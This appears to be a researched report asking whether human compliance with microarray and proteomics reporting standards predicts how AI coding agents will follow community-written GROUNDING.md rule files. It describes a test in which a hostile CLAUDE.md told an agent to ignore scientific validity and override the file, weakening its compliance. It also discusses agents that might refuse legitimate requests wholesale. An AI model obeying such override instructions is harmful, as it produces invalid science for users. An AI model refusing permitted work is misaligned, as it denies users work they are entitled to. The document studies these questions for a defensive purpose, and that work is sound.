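# Do enforced reporting standards predict whether AI coding agents will follow community-written grounding documents?

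## Reporting standards, grounding documents and what counts as enforcement

A minimum information standard is a list of what researchers must report about a type of experiment so that others can interpret and check it. Scientific communities agree on these lists, and since the early 2000s journals and funders have tried, with mixed success, to make authors follow them. A grounding document is a newer kind of document in which a scientific community lists, for AI coding agents, the requirements that any software in its field must satisfy. Palmblad, Ragland and Neely (2026) proposed the form under the name GROUNDING.md in *Agentic AI-assisted coding offers a unique opportunity to instill epistemic grounding*, starting with their own field of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins.

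Palmblad, Ragland and Neely's proposal relies on a comparison between agents and people. In the preprint, they wrote that it is "undoubtedly" easier to make agents adhere to guidelines than humans. In the journal version, *Agentic AI-Assisted Coding Offers a Unique Opportunity to Instill Epistemic Grounding* (2026), they wrote only that it "seems easier". Researchers have measured how often authors obey reporting standards and how often coding agents obey their instruction files. There is hardly any such data on grounding documents, so it would be useful to know whether the long record of human compliance with reporting standards predicts how well agents will follow these documents.

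A written rule works only if the people it addresses read it, can follow it and do follow it, and if someone notices when they don't. An author may never read the reporting standard, or may read it a year after the experiment, when nobody can recover the tissue donors' ages. Another may have the details but leave them out because the paper is late. If no editor checks, neither author faces any consequences. Each of these failures has a counterpart in coding agents, though the causes are often quite different.

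### What the standards ask of authors

MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), which dates from 2001, is the model for most later standards. Microarrays are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. MIAME was meant to let other people interpret microarray data easily and verify the results independently (Orchard, 2025, *What Have Data Standards Ever Done for Us?*).

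NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*, from the US centre that runs a large public archive of such data, list six critical elements:

- the raw data for each assay
- the final processed data behind the conclusions
- the essential facts about each sample, such as tissue, sex, age and dose
- the design of the experiment, including which file belongs to which sample
- a description of the features on the array
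- the laboratory and data-processing protocols

Compliance depends on this content and has nothing to do with the file format or the route of submission.

Proteomics followed with MIAPE, Minimum Information About a Proteomics Experiment, which the field's standards body, the Proteomics Standards Initiative, first developed in 2006. Deutsch, Albar and colleagues (2015), in *Development of data representation standards by the human proteome organization*, describe it as a set of modules for different parts of an experiment, such as gels, the mass spectrometer and the computer analysis. Authors use the modules that apply to their work. The paper also reports that participants kept thinking of more information that would be good to have in some circumstances, and that the group found it hard to cut the list down to a true minimum.

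### Coding agents and the files they read

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little supervision. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and controls which files it reads. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven such systems, prefers the word "harness" and treats the two words as near-synonyms. The core of a scaffold is a loop in which the model proposes an action and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, until the task ends. The smallest system in the study needs about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools and a permission system. Permissions matter for enforcement because they let the scaffold refuse an action that the model has already chosen.

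A context file is a text file of instructions for a coding agent, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The scaffold usually loads it at the start of a session. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent detects the file in the project directory, adds its text to the prompt and keeps it there for the whole session. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to the format's website. Most of the content is routine project instructions. For example, *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes a bioinformatics library whose AGENTS.md has 21 lines on running commands, code style and directory structure. Following those lines would not ensure that an agent got the biology right.

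A coding agent may not load a grounding document automatically. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the company's agent Codex gathers instructions only from files with particular names. It takes at most one file per directory and by default stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. If a scientist puts a file called GROUNDING.md in a project folder without changing any settings, Codex will not include it in its start-up instructions. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md and would need a line in that file to import GROUNDING.md.

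A grounding document differs from an ordinary context file in who writes it and in what happens when it conflicts with the user. According to the AGENTS.md website, the user's explicit chat prompts override everything. Palmblad and colleagues want a document that users can only partly override. It contains hard constraints, which the agent may never break whatever the user asks, and convention parameters, which are community defaults that the user may depart from after a warning. The документ is intended for non-specialists who direct a coding agent in a field whose validity rules they don't know. Such users can't be the final check, since the mistake may well be in their request.

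*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) presents a neuroimaging analysis platform that also separates hard constraints from soft ones. If someone selects features for a predictive model using held-out test data, the platform requires a revised pipeline before it accepts the analysis. It issues a warning if a contested preprocessing step has no sensitivity analysis.

### Four grades of enforcement

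Most of the evidence about authors depends on how strongly they were pushed to comply, and the word "required" is too broad to show that. A journal endorses public data archiving if its instructions recommend it but leave the choice to the author, and mandates it if archiving is a condition of publication, whether or not anyone checks. The Joint Data Archiving Policy, a template that journals can adopt, is a mandate. Its text, which *Enforcing public data archiving policies in academic publishing* (2018) reproduces, requires archiving "as a condition for publication".

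A blocking check is an inspection that holds up the work until the author meets the requirement. For example, a journal might hold a paper until someone on staff has opened the archive and confirmed that the files are there. The American Economic Association has a demanding version. Under its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the association runs authors' code before acceptance, within reasonable limits of time and computing resources, and verifies that the output matches the results in the article.

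A sanction is a penalty for non-compliance, such as rejection, a withheld payment or a fine. Sanctions and checks can exist without each other. For example, a funder that threatens to withhold money but never audits a grant has a written sanction but no check.

The differences between grades can be very large. *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (2013) compared journals by type of policy and found that recommending archiving was only marginally better than having no policy. Data were 17 times more likely to be online where the journal had a mandate. Where the mandate also required a data accessibility statement in the manuscript, the odds were 974 times those at journals without a policy. This is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, so if one paper in a hundred had its data online without a policy, 974 times the odds would mean about 91 in a hundred.

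The statement itself is minor paperwork. Requiring it may work because an editor can quickly see when it is missing, which makes the mandate somewhat like a blocking check. But the journals chose their own policies, and editors who adopt the strictest rule may also be the ones who press authors for data, so the policy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The same grades apply to agents, though not perfectly. *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's context files, describes their contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. A "must" in a context file is therefore a mandate without a check. For anything that has to happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that the scaffold runs at a fixed point, such as before every commit, regardless of what the model does. A hook that stops the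 work from continuing is a blocking check. Sanctions are the hardest grade to apply to agents. An author whose paper is rejected loses a year's work, but an agent has no career to damage, so any penalty has to fall on the person who directed it.

### The running example: false discovery rate

One rule from proteomics will serve as the example throughout. To identify proteins, a laboratory cuts them into pieces called peptides and feeds these into a mass spectrometer, which breaks them up and records a spectrum, a pattern of fragment masses. A search program compares each spectrum with the patterns expected from a database of known protein sequences and returns the best match with a score. Most search programs return a match even for a spectrum that has no correct answer in the database, according to *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications*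 (2007). Nobody can remove these false matches by hand, because the field produces hundreds of thousands of identifications a day, according to *False discovery rates in spectral identification* (Jeong, Kim and Bandeira, 2012).

Laboratories therefore accept some errors and control their share. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of wrong results among those a method reports as found. The usual way to estimate it is to plant sequences that are known to be false. The program searches the real sequences (targets) together with an equal number of decoys, which are typically the real sequences reversed or shuffled. Any match to a decoy must be wrong. If a wrong match is as likely to land on a target as on a decoy, the number of decoy hits above a given score also estimates the number of wrong target hits above that score. Suppose that 10,000 target hits and 100 decoy hits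 score above the threshold:

$$\text{FDR} \approx \frac{\text{decoy hits}}{\text{target hits}} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%$$

About 100 of the 10,000 identifications are probably wrong, and the method gives no clue as to which. A stricter threshold would leave fewer hits of both kinds and usually a lower rate. Real data can come out very close to these round numbers. In one replicate of a lymphoma experiment, *Deepening into Intracellular Signaling Landscape through Integrative Spatial Proteomics and Transcriptomics* lists 10,474 true peptides and 104 false ones, an FDR of 0.98%. (The denominator there is the sum of the two.)

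The division is simple, but mistakes can arise in the steps before it. *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* states the assumption that false matches to targets and to decoys are equally likely. Suppose a home-made program builds its decoys badly, so that they produce only half as many false matches as the real sequences do. The 100 decoy hits then represent about 200 errors, and the true rate is 2%, but the program still reports 1%. Because the program runs without crashing, a non-specialist user has no reason to check the result.

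A 1% FDR at one level also doesn't carry over to the next. If the 9,900 correct matches fall on 2,000 proteins, and each of the 100 wrong ones points to a different protein that isn't in the sample, the list has 2,100 proteins and nearly 5% of them are false. Palmblad and colleagues concede that the field has no consensus on how to calculate the FDR robustly at its various levels, even though their draft makes it a hard constraint.

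### Reporting rules and validity rules

MIAME and MIAPE consist of reporting rules, which require researchers to disclose what they did, whereas a hard constraint is typically a validity rule, which requires them to do it in a particular way. Deutsch and colleagues stress that the Proteomics Standards Initiative never tried to stipulate how anyone should do an experiment. The Initiative sets no FDR threshold in its guidelines, but asks authors to state which threshold they applied and by what method, so that readers can judge the quality for themselves. An author who accepts and fully reports a 5% FDR complies with MIAPE but breaks the hard constraint that Palmblad and colleagues give as their example, an FDR of at most 1% by the target-decoy method. An author who runs a flawless analysis but forgets to mention the threshold breaks only the reporting rule.

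The comparison between authors and agents is imperfect because most of the evidence on human authors concerns disclosure, which can fail for reasons, such as reluctance to share data, that have little to do with whether someone can calculate an error rate. Rules about disclosure and rules about calculation also need different checks. An editor can see whether a paper states a threshold by reading the methods section, but checking whether a program estimates the FDR correctly requires examining the code or running it on data where the answer is known.

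The rules for human scientists and for agents overlap, though. Human scientists must follow some validity rules too. *The cancer proteomic landscape and the HUPO Cancer Proteome Project* summarises the Human Proteome Project's guidelines, which require a protein-level FDR below 1% and at least two uniquely matching peptides for each protein. Deutsch and colleagues note that journals with their own proteomics guidelines tend to add minimum-quality criteria. Grounding documents also contain reporting rules. Palmblad and colleagues want agents to record the exact versions of the software they use, and the neuroimaging platform blocks an analysis that lacks a record of how the user split the data for training and testing. Evidence from reporting standards applies most directly to rules of this kind.

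### What a good prediction would need

The basic measure for both reporting standards and grounding documents is the compliance rate, the share of cases in which authors or agents followed a rule that applied to them. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether a case is a paper, a checklist item, an instruction or a whole session. If authors satisfy each of ten items 90% of the time, and the lapses are independent, only about 35% of papers satisfy all ten. A study that counts items and a study that counts papers could therefore seem to contradict each other even when they describe the same authors.

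Even if both are measured in the same units, the compliance rate among authors predicts the rate among agents only if authors and agents fail to comply for the same reasons, or if the enforcement mechanism works whatever the reason.

Researchers and agents seem to fall short for mostly different reasons. Filling in sample details is tedious and brings the author little benefit, and Orchard recalls an early fear that others would misinterpret raw data or publish from it first. Neither reason applies to an agent, but the scaffold may not load the file, or two files may conflict, in which case Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one arbitrarily. The rules themselves overlap somewhat. Anthropic advises users to keep a context file under 200 lines and to write instructions concrete enough to verify, because long files and vague wording reduce adherence. There was a similar worry about over-long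 checklists at the Proteomics Standards Initiative, though the mechanism is probably different in researchers and language models.

The second condition is more promising. An editor who holds back every paper without a working link to its data gets the link from forgetful and secretive authors alike. Similarly, a hook that blocks a commit until an FDR test passes works the same way whether the agent never loaded the rule or loaded it and later stopped following it. If blocking checks raised compliance among authors where endorsements and bare mandates did not, that finding has a fair chance of carrying over to agents, though the specific percentages are much less likely to.

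Checks on coding agents would also share the weaknesses of checks on papers. A link can lead to an empty folder, and a program can pass its test and fail on real data. Someone also has to install the check. A journal can refuse to publish a paper that fails its checks, whereas the person running a coding agent on a laptop can usually decide which hooks it has.

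## GROUNDING.md: the proposal from proteomics and its first test

Established software groups have spent decades refining proteomics programs such as MaxQuant and Skyline. With a coding agent, one person can now produce a new program for the same job in minutes. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-generated software in health informatics, reports that in June 2025 a researcher published a complete proteomics analysis platform after giving a language model four prompts. The work took less than ten minutes and cost less than two dollars, and the researcher wrote none of the code. AI agents also write everything in agentomics, a public collection of proteomics and metabolomics tools, according to its AGENTS.md.

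Palmblad and colleagues report a fair amount of unease about this in their field but also see a chance to get the field's guidelines followed. People who write software by hand have to know the guidelines and remember to apply them, often when the program is nearly finished. An agent can receive them before it writes the first line. The three researchers posted their proposal as a preprint in April 2026, and the *Journal of Proteome Research* published a revised version in July. Both versions introduce GROUNDING.md, point to a draft file for proteomics and describe a small test of it.

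### Four files, from the session to the field

The proposal places GROUNDING.md above three kinds of file that developers already use with coding agents. Palmblad and colleagues illustrate the difference with a filter that removes identifications above a chosen false discovery rate.

| File | Applies to | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| plan.md | one session | Build this tool now, in these steps |
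| AGENTS.md | one project | Use Python and store the outputs here |
| SKILL.md | one technique | Follow these steps to build an FDR filter |
| GROUNDING.md | a whole field | Any FDR filter must satisfy these requirements |

The wider a file's scope, the less often it should change and the more authority it should have. If the plan includes something that the grounding document forbids, the agent should follow the grounding document.

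The authors argue that hard constraints can't go in a SKILL.md because a skill covers only one technique, such as a particular FDR algorithm. The agent also decides when to open a skill, so an agent that left out error control altogether might never open the skill that explains it. GROUNDING.md should therefore always be in the agent's context. It contains no instructions on how to build anything, though a field could publish approved skills alongside it.

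Today's scaffolds don't recognise this ranking. The authors hope AI companies will train it into their models or scaffold makers will build it in, and they name language models among the intended readers of their paper. Until then, they recommend loading the file through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's messages.

### What the draft requires

The proteomics draft has sections on functional correctness, efficiency, interoperability and testing, and another on topics that need neither constraints nor defaults. It leaves out security and project management. More specialised branches of the field would keep their own files and refer to the main one.

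Under one hard constraint, HC-FDR-01, identifications "must use valid false discovery control rather than ad hoc significance thresholds". This applies to peptides and to peptide-spectrum matches (PSMs), each of which pairs a spectrum with a peptide. If a user asks for a program that keeps every match with a score above 50, the agent should refuse, explain the problem and propose a valid alternative. Under another hard constraint, if a user asks the agent to remove the quality-control checks that show whether the results are reliable, it may do so only if it replaces them with something scientifically valid.

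Convention parameters give the user more choice. For example, MaxLFQ is the default method for combining peptide measurements into an amount for each protein. A user may choose a different method, but the agent should warn the user and record the choice.

The draft is more lenient in places than the argument for it suggests. The authors say a grounding document could prevent an agent from making classic errors, such as searching for more than 50 variable modifications at once. A variable modification is a chemical change that a peptide may or may not carry, so the search program has to consider both possibilities at every site. A peptide with ten such sites already has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ forms, and the search soon becomes unmanageable. Yet the draft treats the size of the search as a convention parameter, so the agent would only warn the user, who may not know what a variable modification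 is.

The FDR rule also comes in two versions. The example in the article's text limits the FDR to 1%, estimated with decoys. HC-FDR-01 gives no number, and a companion rule requires a valid decoy strategy only where the workflow depends on one. A program can check the 1% limit, but someone has to judge whether a decoy strategy is "valid".

### Six requests that the agent should refuse

Palmblad and colleagues tested the draft in Claude Code, but with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super instead of an Anthropic model. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters and is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. They chose it because they had access to it, and they acknowledge that it is not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

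They wrote six prompts, each requesting something that would break a different hard constraint. Every session started fresh and consisted of a single request and response. In some sessions the agent also received a hostile CLAUDE.md with instructions to ignore scientific validity and do what the user wanted. Few real projects would be so blunt, but many might have instructions to keep things simple and not argue.

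To pass, the agent had to refuse to write the code and explain why the approach was scientifically invalid. The preprint by Palmblad and colleagues also required it to cite the relevant constraint, which the journal version asks for only "where possible". The agent failed if it wrote valid code instead of refusing, as it would by quietly including decoys when a user asked for a search without them. The statistics might be good, but the authors want a grounding document to stop invalid requests rather than guide the agent around them.

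There is a case for being this strict, since a user who hears no objection may take the decoys out again later. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because the test measures how often the agent objects, and the share of sessions that avoid invalid code could be higher than that rate.

The article describes the results in words and gives no pass rates for each condition. The authors conclude that the file can "substantially increase compliance" but doesn't guarantee it. Compliance fell when other instructions explicitly told the agent to override the file or when the rules were worded more weakly. Loading the file through the system prompt worked more consistently than marking it off with XML tags, which are labels at the beginning and end of a piece of text. The order of the files also affected compliance.

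The effect of wording is the most revealing of these findings. In the preprint, Palmblad and colleagues attributed the file's authority largely to its explicit language, and they warned that similar language elsewhere in the context could cause conflicts. In principle, a grounding document gets its authority from the scientific community behind it, but an agent reading a text file cannot tell whether a standards body approved it or one person wrote it alone. If agents follow the file mainly because it is firmly worded, anyone could undermine it by writing contrary instructions just as firmly.

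### What the test left out

The authors acknowledge several limits of their test. They tried one model in one scaffold and did not test frontier models. They don't know whether the agent would still obey the file late in a long session, after a lot of other text had accumulated. They also did not plant errors in existing code to see whether the agent would find them.

The test didn't measure wrongful refusals either. The correct response to all six prompts was a refusal, so an agent that refused every request with a plausible explanation would have passed. Scientists would soon stop using such an agent, or delete GROUNDING.md.

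The test also has only six prompts, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of high reliability. An agent that refuses such requests only 60% of the time would still refuse all six about one time in twenty ($0.6^6 \approx 0.05$).

A more serious gap, which the authors don't discuss, is that every prompt asked for a violation. Non-specialists will often ask for something reasonable, such as a list of the proteins in a sample, and get a program with a mistake in it. The home-made program with badly built decoys, which reports an FDR of 1% when the true rate is 2%, could easily be written this way. With no improper request to refuse, the agent would have to notice that its own code broke the rule, and the test didn't examine whether agents do that.

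The authors recommend that users run such prompts in their own scaffold to check whether the file has loaded properly. This is sensible, because an update to the model or scaffold could change the result. A correct response would show that the agent had read the rules, but not that its code followed them.

### Are agents easier to instruct than people?

The authors softened several of their claims between April and July.

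| Subject | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Getting agents rather than humans to follow guidelines | "Undoubtedly it is easier" | "It seems easier" |
| Grounding documents | a "necessary component" | a "useful component" |
| Hard constraints | "override all other contexts" | take precedence "when properly loaded" |
| Attempts by non-experts to override the file | the file "resists" them | resistance "is not absolute" |

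New experiments don't seem to explain the change. The preprint already reported that compliance fell under override instructions and weaker wording, and it listed the same untested conditions. The journal version brings the claims closer to that evidence.

Neither version compares agents with people. To do so directly, researchers might give a group of junior bioinformaticians the same file and the same six requests and count how many object. Without such a comparison, the claim rests on general impressions of how people and agents behave.

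Those impressions give it some support. An agent can receive the whole document at the start of every job, and it has no deadline to meet and no data to keep private. But a bioinformatician who has learned why decoys matter will probably still know it next month, and is unlikely to abandon the idea because a file in the project folder says to. An agent depends on someone loading the document every time. It may well be easier to get an agent than a person to read the rules, but harder to make sure the agent gives them priority. The evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than "seems easier."

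The authors don't expect the text alone to be enough. They say GROUNDING.md is designed to support enforcement when combined with a suitable loading method, validators, tests or checks in the scaffold. The journal version adds that such checks must be able to block non-compliant output, but the proposal doesn't supply them.

Some of the parts are available. *Verifiable FDR Diagnostics for Proteomics* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, includes a check of whether false matches are equally likely to land on targets and decoys, an assumption that badly built decoys violate. Someone would still have to connect a package like this to the scaffold and decide which results should stop the work.

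### Who decides what is valid?

A hard constraint needs a community that agrees on it, and the proteomics community does not agree on the FDR. On this point, Palmblad and colleagues cite *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (Wen, Freestone and colleagues, 2025), which examines how researchers test whether a program's stated error rate is right.

The usual test is an entrapment experiment. Researchers add protein sequences that can't be in the sample, such as those from the castor bean, to the database without identifying them to the program. Any match to these sequences is an error, so the researchers can use the matches to check the error rate that the program estimated from decoys.

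The difficulty lies in turning the count into a rate. Let $N_T$ be the number of accepted matches to the original sequences, $N_E$ the number of accepted matches to the entrapment sequences, and $r$ the size of the entrapment set relative to the original one. One valid estimate is:

$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{N_E\,(1 + 1/r)}{N_T + N_E}$$

The $1/r$ accounts for wrong matches to original sequences, which nobody can detect directly. If the two sets are the same size ($r = 1$), there is probably about one such error for every wrong match to an entrapment sequence. With 9,900 original matches and 100 entrapment matches, the estimate is 200 wrong matches out of 10,000, or 2%.

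Some published studies left out the $1/r$. On the same data they would get 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, and conclude that a program with a stated FDR of 1% was working correctly. Wen and colleagues proved that the shortened formula gives only a lower bound, which can show that a program fails to control its error rate but not that it succeeds. The full formula tends to overestimate, so in this example we can't tell whether the program keeps to 1%. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published analyses and found that only three used entrapment validly.

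They then tested popular programs themselves. Programs for data-dependent acquisition, in which the mass spectrometer selects individual peptides to fragment, generally seemed to control the FDR. In data-independent acquisition (DIA), the instrument fragments many peptides together. None of the three DIA programs they tested (DIA-NN, Spectronaut and EncyclopeDIA) consistently controlled the FDR for peptides, and the problem was much worse for proteins.

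The hard constraint is therefore difficult to word. A limit of 1% is easy to check, but a program can report 1% when the true rate is higher. Requiring "valid" control is right in principle but leaves the agent to decide what counts as valid. An agent that interpreted the word strictly might refuse to use any of the three DIA programs, while a lenient one might accept whatever figure the program reported. HC-FDR-01 also covers individual peptide-spectrum matches, for which Wen and colleagues call control by the standard decoy method "inherently problematic".

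The authors suggest that the field could treat disputed points as convention parameters, or that an authoritative body could choose a rule and make it a hard constraint. They concede that parts of the FDR rule in their own draft might need to become convention parameters. It would be reasonable to keep a hard constraint that every analysis estimate and control its error rate by a recognised method, and to leave the choice of method as a default. The drawback is that non-specialists would then get warnings about the questions they are least able to judge.

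A ruling from an authoritative body would be clearer, and agents could follow it even while statisticians kept arguing. But it might obstruct people trying to improve the method. Wen and colleagues criticised the old ways of estimating the error rate and introduced a new one in the same paper. If a researcher asked an agent to implement an unfamiliar method like that, the agent might refuse because the method was not on the approved list.

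### Consensus and the interim drafts

For governance, Palmblad and colleagues envisage numbered releases on GitHub, each with a permanent, citable identifier. Anyone could propose changes through GitHub's public issue tracker. Programs would record which version the agent had used, so that a reviewer could look up the rules that applied. Palmblad and colleagues don't say who would settle disputes, though they suggest that the work might be coordinated with bodies such as HUPO-PSI, the Proteomics Standards Initiative that produced MIAPE.

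HUPO-PSI's formal review process can be slow. According to its *History of PSI DocProc submissions*, the initiative received the first draft of mzQC, a format for quality-control data, in December 2020 and released the final version in February 2024. The reviewers spent 14 of those months waiting for the authors' revision. A smaller format for molecular interactions took seven months, from June 2025 to January 2026.

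The initiative shortened the public part of the review from 60 days to 45 in 2021, according to HUPO-PSI's *PSI Document Process (DocProc) Definition* (2021). Nobody commented publicly on the molecular interactions format, a major update to the format for peptide identifications in 2024, or a new minimum information standard in 2026. In such cases, the "community" that approves a standard consists of its authors, a steering committee and two or three invited reviewers. They may well be the right people, but their approval is weaker evidence of consensus than a hard constraint seems to imply.

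Because expert consensus takes so long, Palmblad and colleagues propose that, in the meantime, language models could draft grounding documents for other fields from existing guidelines and reporting standards. The drafts would be labeled "provisional", and experts could correct them in public. Their own proteomics file is similar, since they wrote it with AI assistance and don't present it as the field's final guideline.

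In the test, agents followed the rules less reliably when the wording was weaker, so a draft with suitably tentative language might have little effect. They would probably follow a draft full of firm commands more often, but no community would yet have agreed to those commands. The test used an unofficial draft, and the authors still reported a substantial increase in compliance. That is encouraging if the draft's rules are correct, but an agent might follow a mistaken rule just as readily.

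### Responses and similar projects

The most detailed outside response, *Epistemic Grounding for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), came out in the same month as the preprint and explains how to get OpenAI's Codex to use the file. Vaughan suggests adding a passage to AGENTS.md that tells the agent to read the grounding document and give it priority over the user's prompts. This gets the file loaded, but user prompts override AGENTS.md by convention, so an insistent user might still get the agent to go against the grounding document.

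Vaughan regards such text as advisory and adds a hook for "genuine enforcement", but the sample hook leaves much work to do. It checks the agent's edits for one kind of search and flags them if the term "fdr_threshold" is missing, so code that includes the term passes even if its calculation is wrong. If someone deletes GROUNDING.md, every edit passes. Vaughan also warns that in fields without a body like HUPO-PSI, teams would write their own constraints and might encode one person's opinion as consensus. Palmblad and colleagues similarly worry that files from individual institutions could cause the fragmentation that grounding documents are supposed to prevent.

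Supporters of the idea have also asked the makers of the coding tool Cursor to recognise the file and give it priority over other context. Their forum post, *GROUNDING.MD*, acknowledges that the system prompt achieves this only "most of the time". It adds that people are producing more such files outside proteomics, but names none.

HUPO-PSI had not officially adopted a grounding document by the summer of 2026, when the list of guidelines and formats on its website contained none. The initiative has started a working group on AI, which could oversee one. Most of the group's goals concern making public proteomics data usable for AI, but according to HUPO-PSI's *AI-readiness* page, it also aims to "support and standardize the use of AI in workflows". The initiative's next spring meeting is in April 2027.

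Other scientific groups are working on the same problem, but usually a project or an institution is in charge instead of a field. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) offers a template context file with a heading for "Scientific acceptance criteria", where each project fills in its own quantitative checks, physical constraints or expert reviews. A non-specialist using the template would have to fill in the part that requires a specialist. *LLMoxie* (2026) describes a platform on which a research software centre packages its knowledge of scientific programming and particular fields as plugins for coding agents. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (Ganji, 2026) presents a system that lets users supply the documents themselves and includes a code editor that enforces field-specific rules.

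*PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for genome engineering, puts the safeguards in the tools instead. It is partly for non-specialists, such as an immunologist who has to choose where to insert a gene but isn't an expert on the enzymes involved. The agent gets its figures from 22 specialised tools, which return results with citations and flag what remains unknown. Models that used the tools reported no unsupported quantities, whereas the same models without them invented almost every quantity. The developers argue that a layer of tools may be a more useful contribution than another agent, because people rewrite agents every few months while the scientific calculations stay the same. However, they compared models with and without the tools, so the result doesn't show how well the models would have done with a written rule against inventing figures.

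## MIAME: what happened when journals required microarray data

GROUNDING.md has had one small test, while MIAME, the microarray standard, has a record of more than twenty years. The scientists who needed the data wrote MIAME, leading journals adopted it within a year, and public archives took the files free of charge. Even with these advantages, audits from 2008 to 2013 found that about half or more of the papers did not meet the standard.

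### From guideline to condition of publication

*Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues, December 2001) proposed the standard. Its six elements require "dozens of bits of information", according to *Journal trio embraces MIAME* (DeFrancesco, 2002). For example, a laboratory that tests a drug on twenty mice, with one array per mouse, has to supply twenty raw files, the processed results, each animal's sex, age and dose, and a key that matches the files to the animals. Without the key, another group could not tell which measurements came from treated mice.

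In the summer of 2002, the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society (MGED), which developed MIAME, wrote to journals urging them to adopt it. By October, *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* had agreed, and *Nature* applied the rule to papers submitted after 1 December. Some editors welcomed the help. Vivian Siegel, the editor of *Cell*, told DeFrancesco that editors had been "very much in the dark" about what would make the data useful to other people.

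But journals adopted different versions of the rule. *Nature* and *Cell* also made authors submit their data to a public archive. *Genome Biology* only urged them to, because its editors thought the archives weren't yet user-friendly, and *Science* and *PNAS* held off altogether. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would make MIAME compliance mandatory but leave deposit optional for the time being. Authors had to confirm in writing that their full dataset would stay free online for at least two years. The journal exempted papers that used an array only to find one or a few genes for closer study. A dataset that met the MIAME requirement at one journal could therefore be turned down by another.

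By 2004 most major journals required compliance with MIAME, but much of the data was on authors' own websites in a variety of formats. Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004), in *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, therefore asked all journals to make deposit in a public archive a condition of publication. Their open letter on behalf of MGED listed three acceptable archives: NCBI's Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), ArrayExpress in Europe and CIBEX in Japan. At a minimum, they wanted journals to require an accession number, the identifier an archive gives each dataset, and print it in the paper.

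MGED had not asked for this in 2001 because the archives were new and submitting data was very burdensome. Ball and colleagues argued that better software had since made it easier, though they admitted that preparing compliant data could still take "considerable time and effort". They kept authors primarily responsible for compliance. Referees would be able to see the data confidentially before publication, but acceptance didn't depend on anyone inspecting it.

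### What the audits found

Ochsner and colleagues (2008) searched 20 journals for papers from 2007 that had generated new microarray data, then checked the text of each for a statement that the data were public. *Recall and bias of retrieving gene expression microarray datasets through PubMed identifiers* (Piwowar and Chapman, 2010) reports that the search found 397 papers and that data were available for 186 of them (47%). Some of those datasets may still have lacked other things that MIAME requires.

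Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares?*, automated the search for shared data to cover more papers than reading by hand allows. A full-text search found 11,603 articles from 2000 to 2009 whose studies appeared to have generated microarray data. A program then looked for a dataset linked to each article in GEO or ArrayExpress and found one for 25% of them. The rate rose from less than 5% in 2001 to between 30% and 35% in 2007–2009.

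Such a program misses some public data. Authors frequently submit a dataset before their paper has a number in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, and the field for the citation stays empty. Others put the files on a laboratory website. When Piwowar and Chapman tried the method on Ochsner's 397 papers, it found 77% of the datasets known to be public. Piwowar therefore divided the recent rate by that figure:

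$$\frac{0.35}{0.77} \approx 0.45$$

This gives about 45% of recent studies, close to Ochsner's 47%.

The true rate may be a little higher. About 10% of the articles the search found had probably not generated microarray data. If none of those had a linked dataset, the 35% becomes 39% and the corrected figure is about 50%. The correction may also be too small for the field as a whole, because the 77% came from a sample that left out the least-cited journals, and the program was worse at finding datasets from the less-cited journals in that sample.

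*Public Availability of Published Research Data in High-Impact Journals* (Alsheikh-Ali, Qureshi and colleagues, 2011) checked whether papers followed the data policies of the journals that published them. It examined the first ten research papers of 2009 in each of the 50 journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles). Of the 500 papers, 351 were subject to a data policy, and 208 of those (59%) did not fully follow it. In 73% of those 208, or about 150 papers, the authors had not deposited microarray data.

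Their measure was lenient when a journal asked only for a statement that the authors were willing to share their data. A paper with that statement passed, whether or not anyone could then get the data. The measure was also strict, because the team judged papers by policies they read in May 2009, some months after most authors would have submitted. A few authors may have broken a rule that didn't exist when they submitted, though Alsheikh-Ali and colleagues doubt that policies changed much in so short a time.

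Witwer's 2013 audit checked 127 papers against the whole MIAME standard. The papers, from July 2011 to April 2012, used arrays to measure microRNAs, short RNA molecules that influence how genes work. The journals supposedly required MIAME compliance, according to Retraction Watch's *Study finds many authors aren’t sharing data when they publish*. Yet fewer than 40% of the papers reported submitting data, and almost 75% were non-compliant. If all the compliant papers reported submitting data, then around a third of the papers that did so still left out something MIAME requires.

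### Why a mandate alone fell short

In an interview about *Data Submission and Quality in Microarray Based MicroRNA Profiling*, an audit published in Clinical Chemistry, Witwer said that in many cases authors didn't comply because they didn't know the requirements. Many researchers were new to microRNAs and had little experience with large datasets. They were in much the same position as non-specialist users of a coding agent.

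Others knew the rules and objected to them. Witwer recalled a respected colleague who told a meeting that he wouldn't submit his data because he didn't want a "labless lab" going through them and publishing something. Witwer argued in response that publicly funded researchers don't own their data. Explaining the rule better would not have helped with this colleague, who already understood it.

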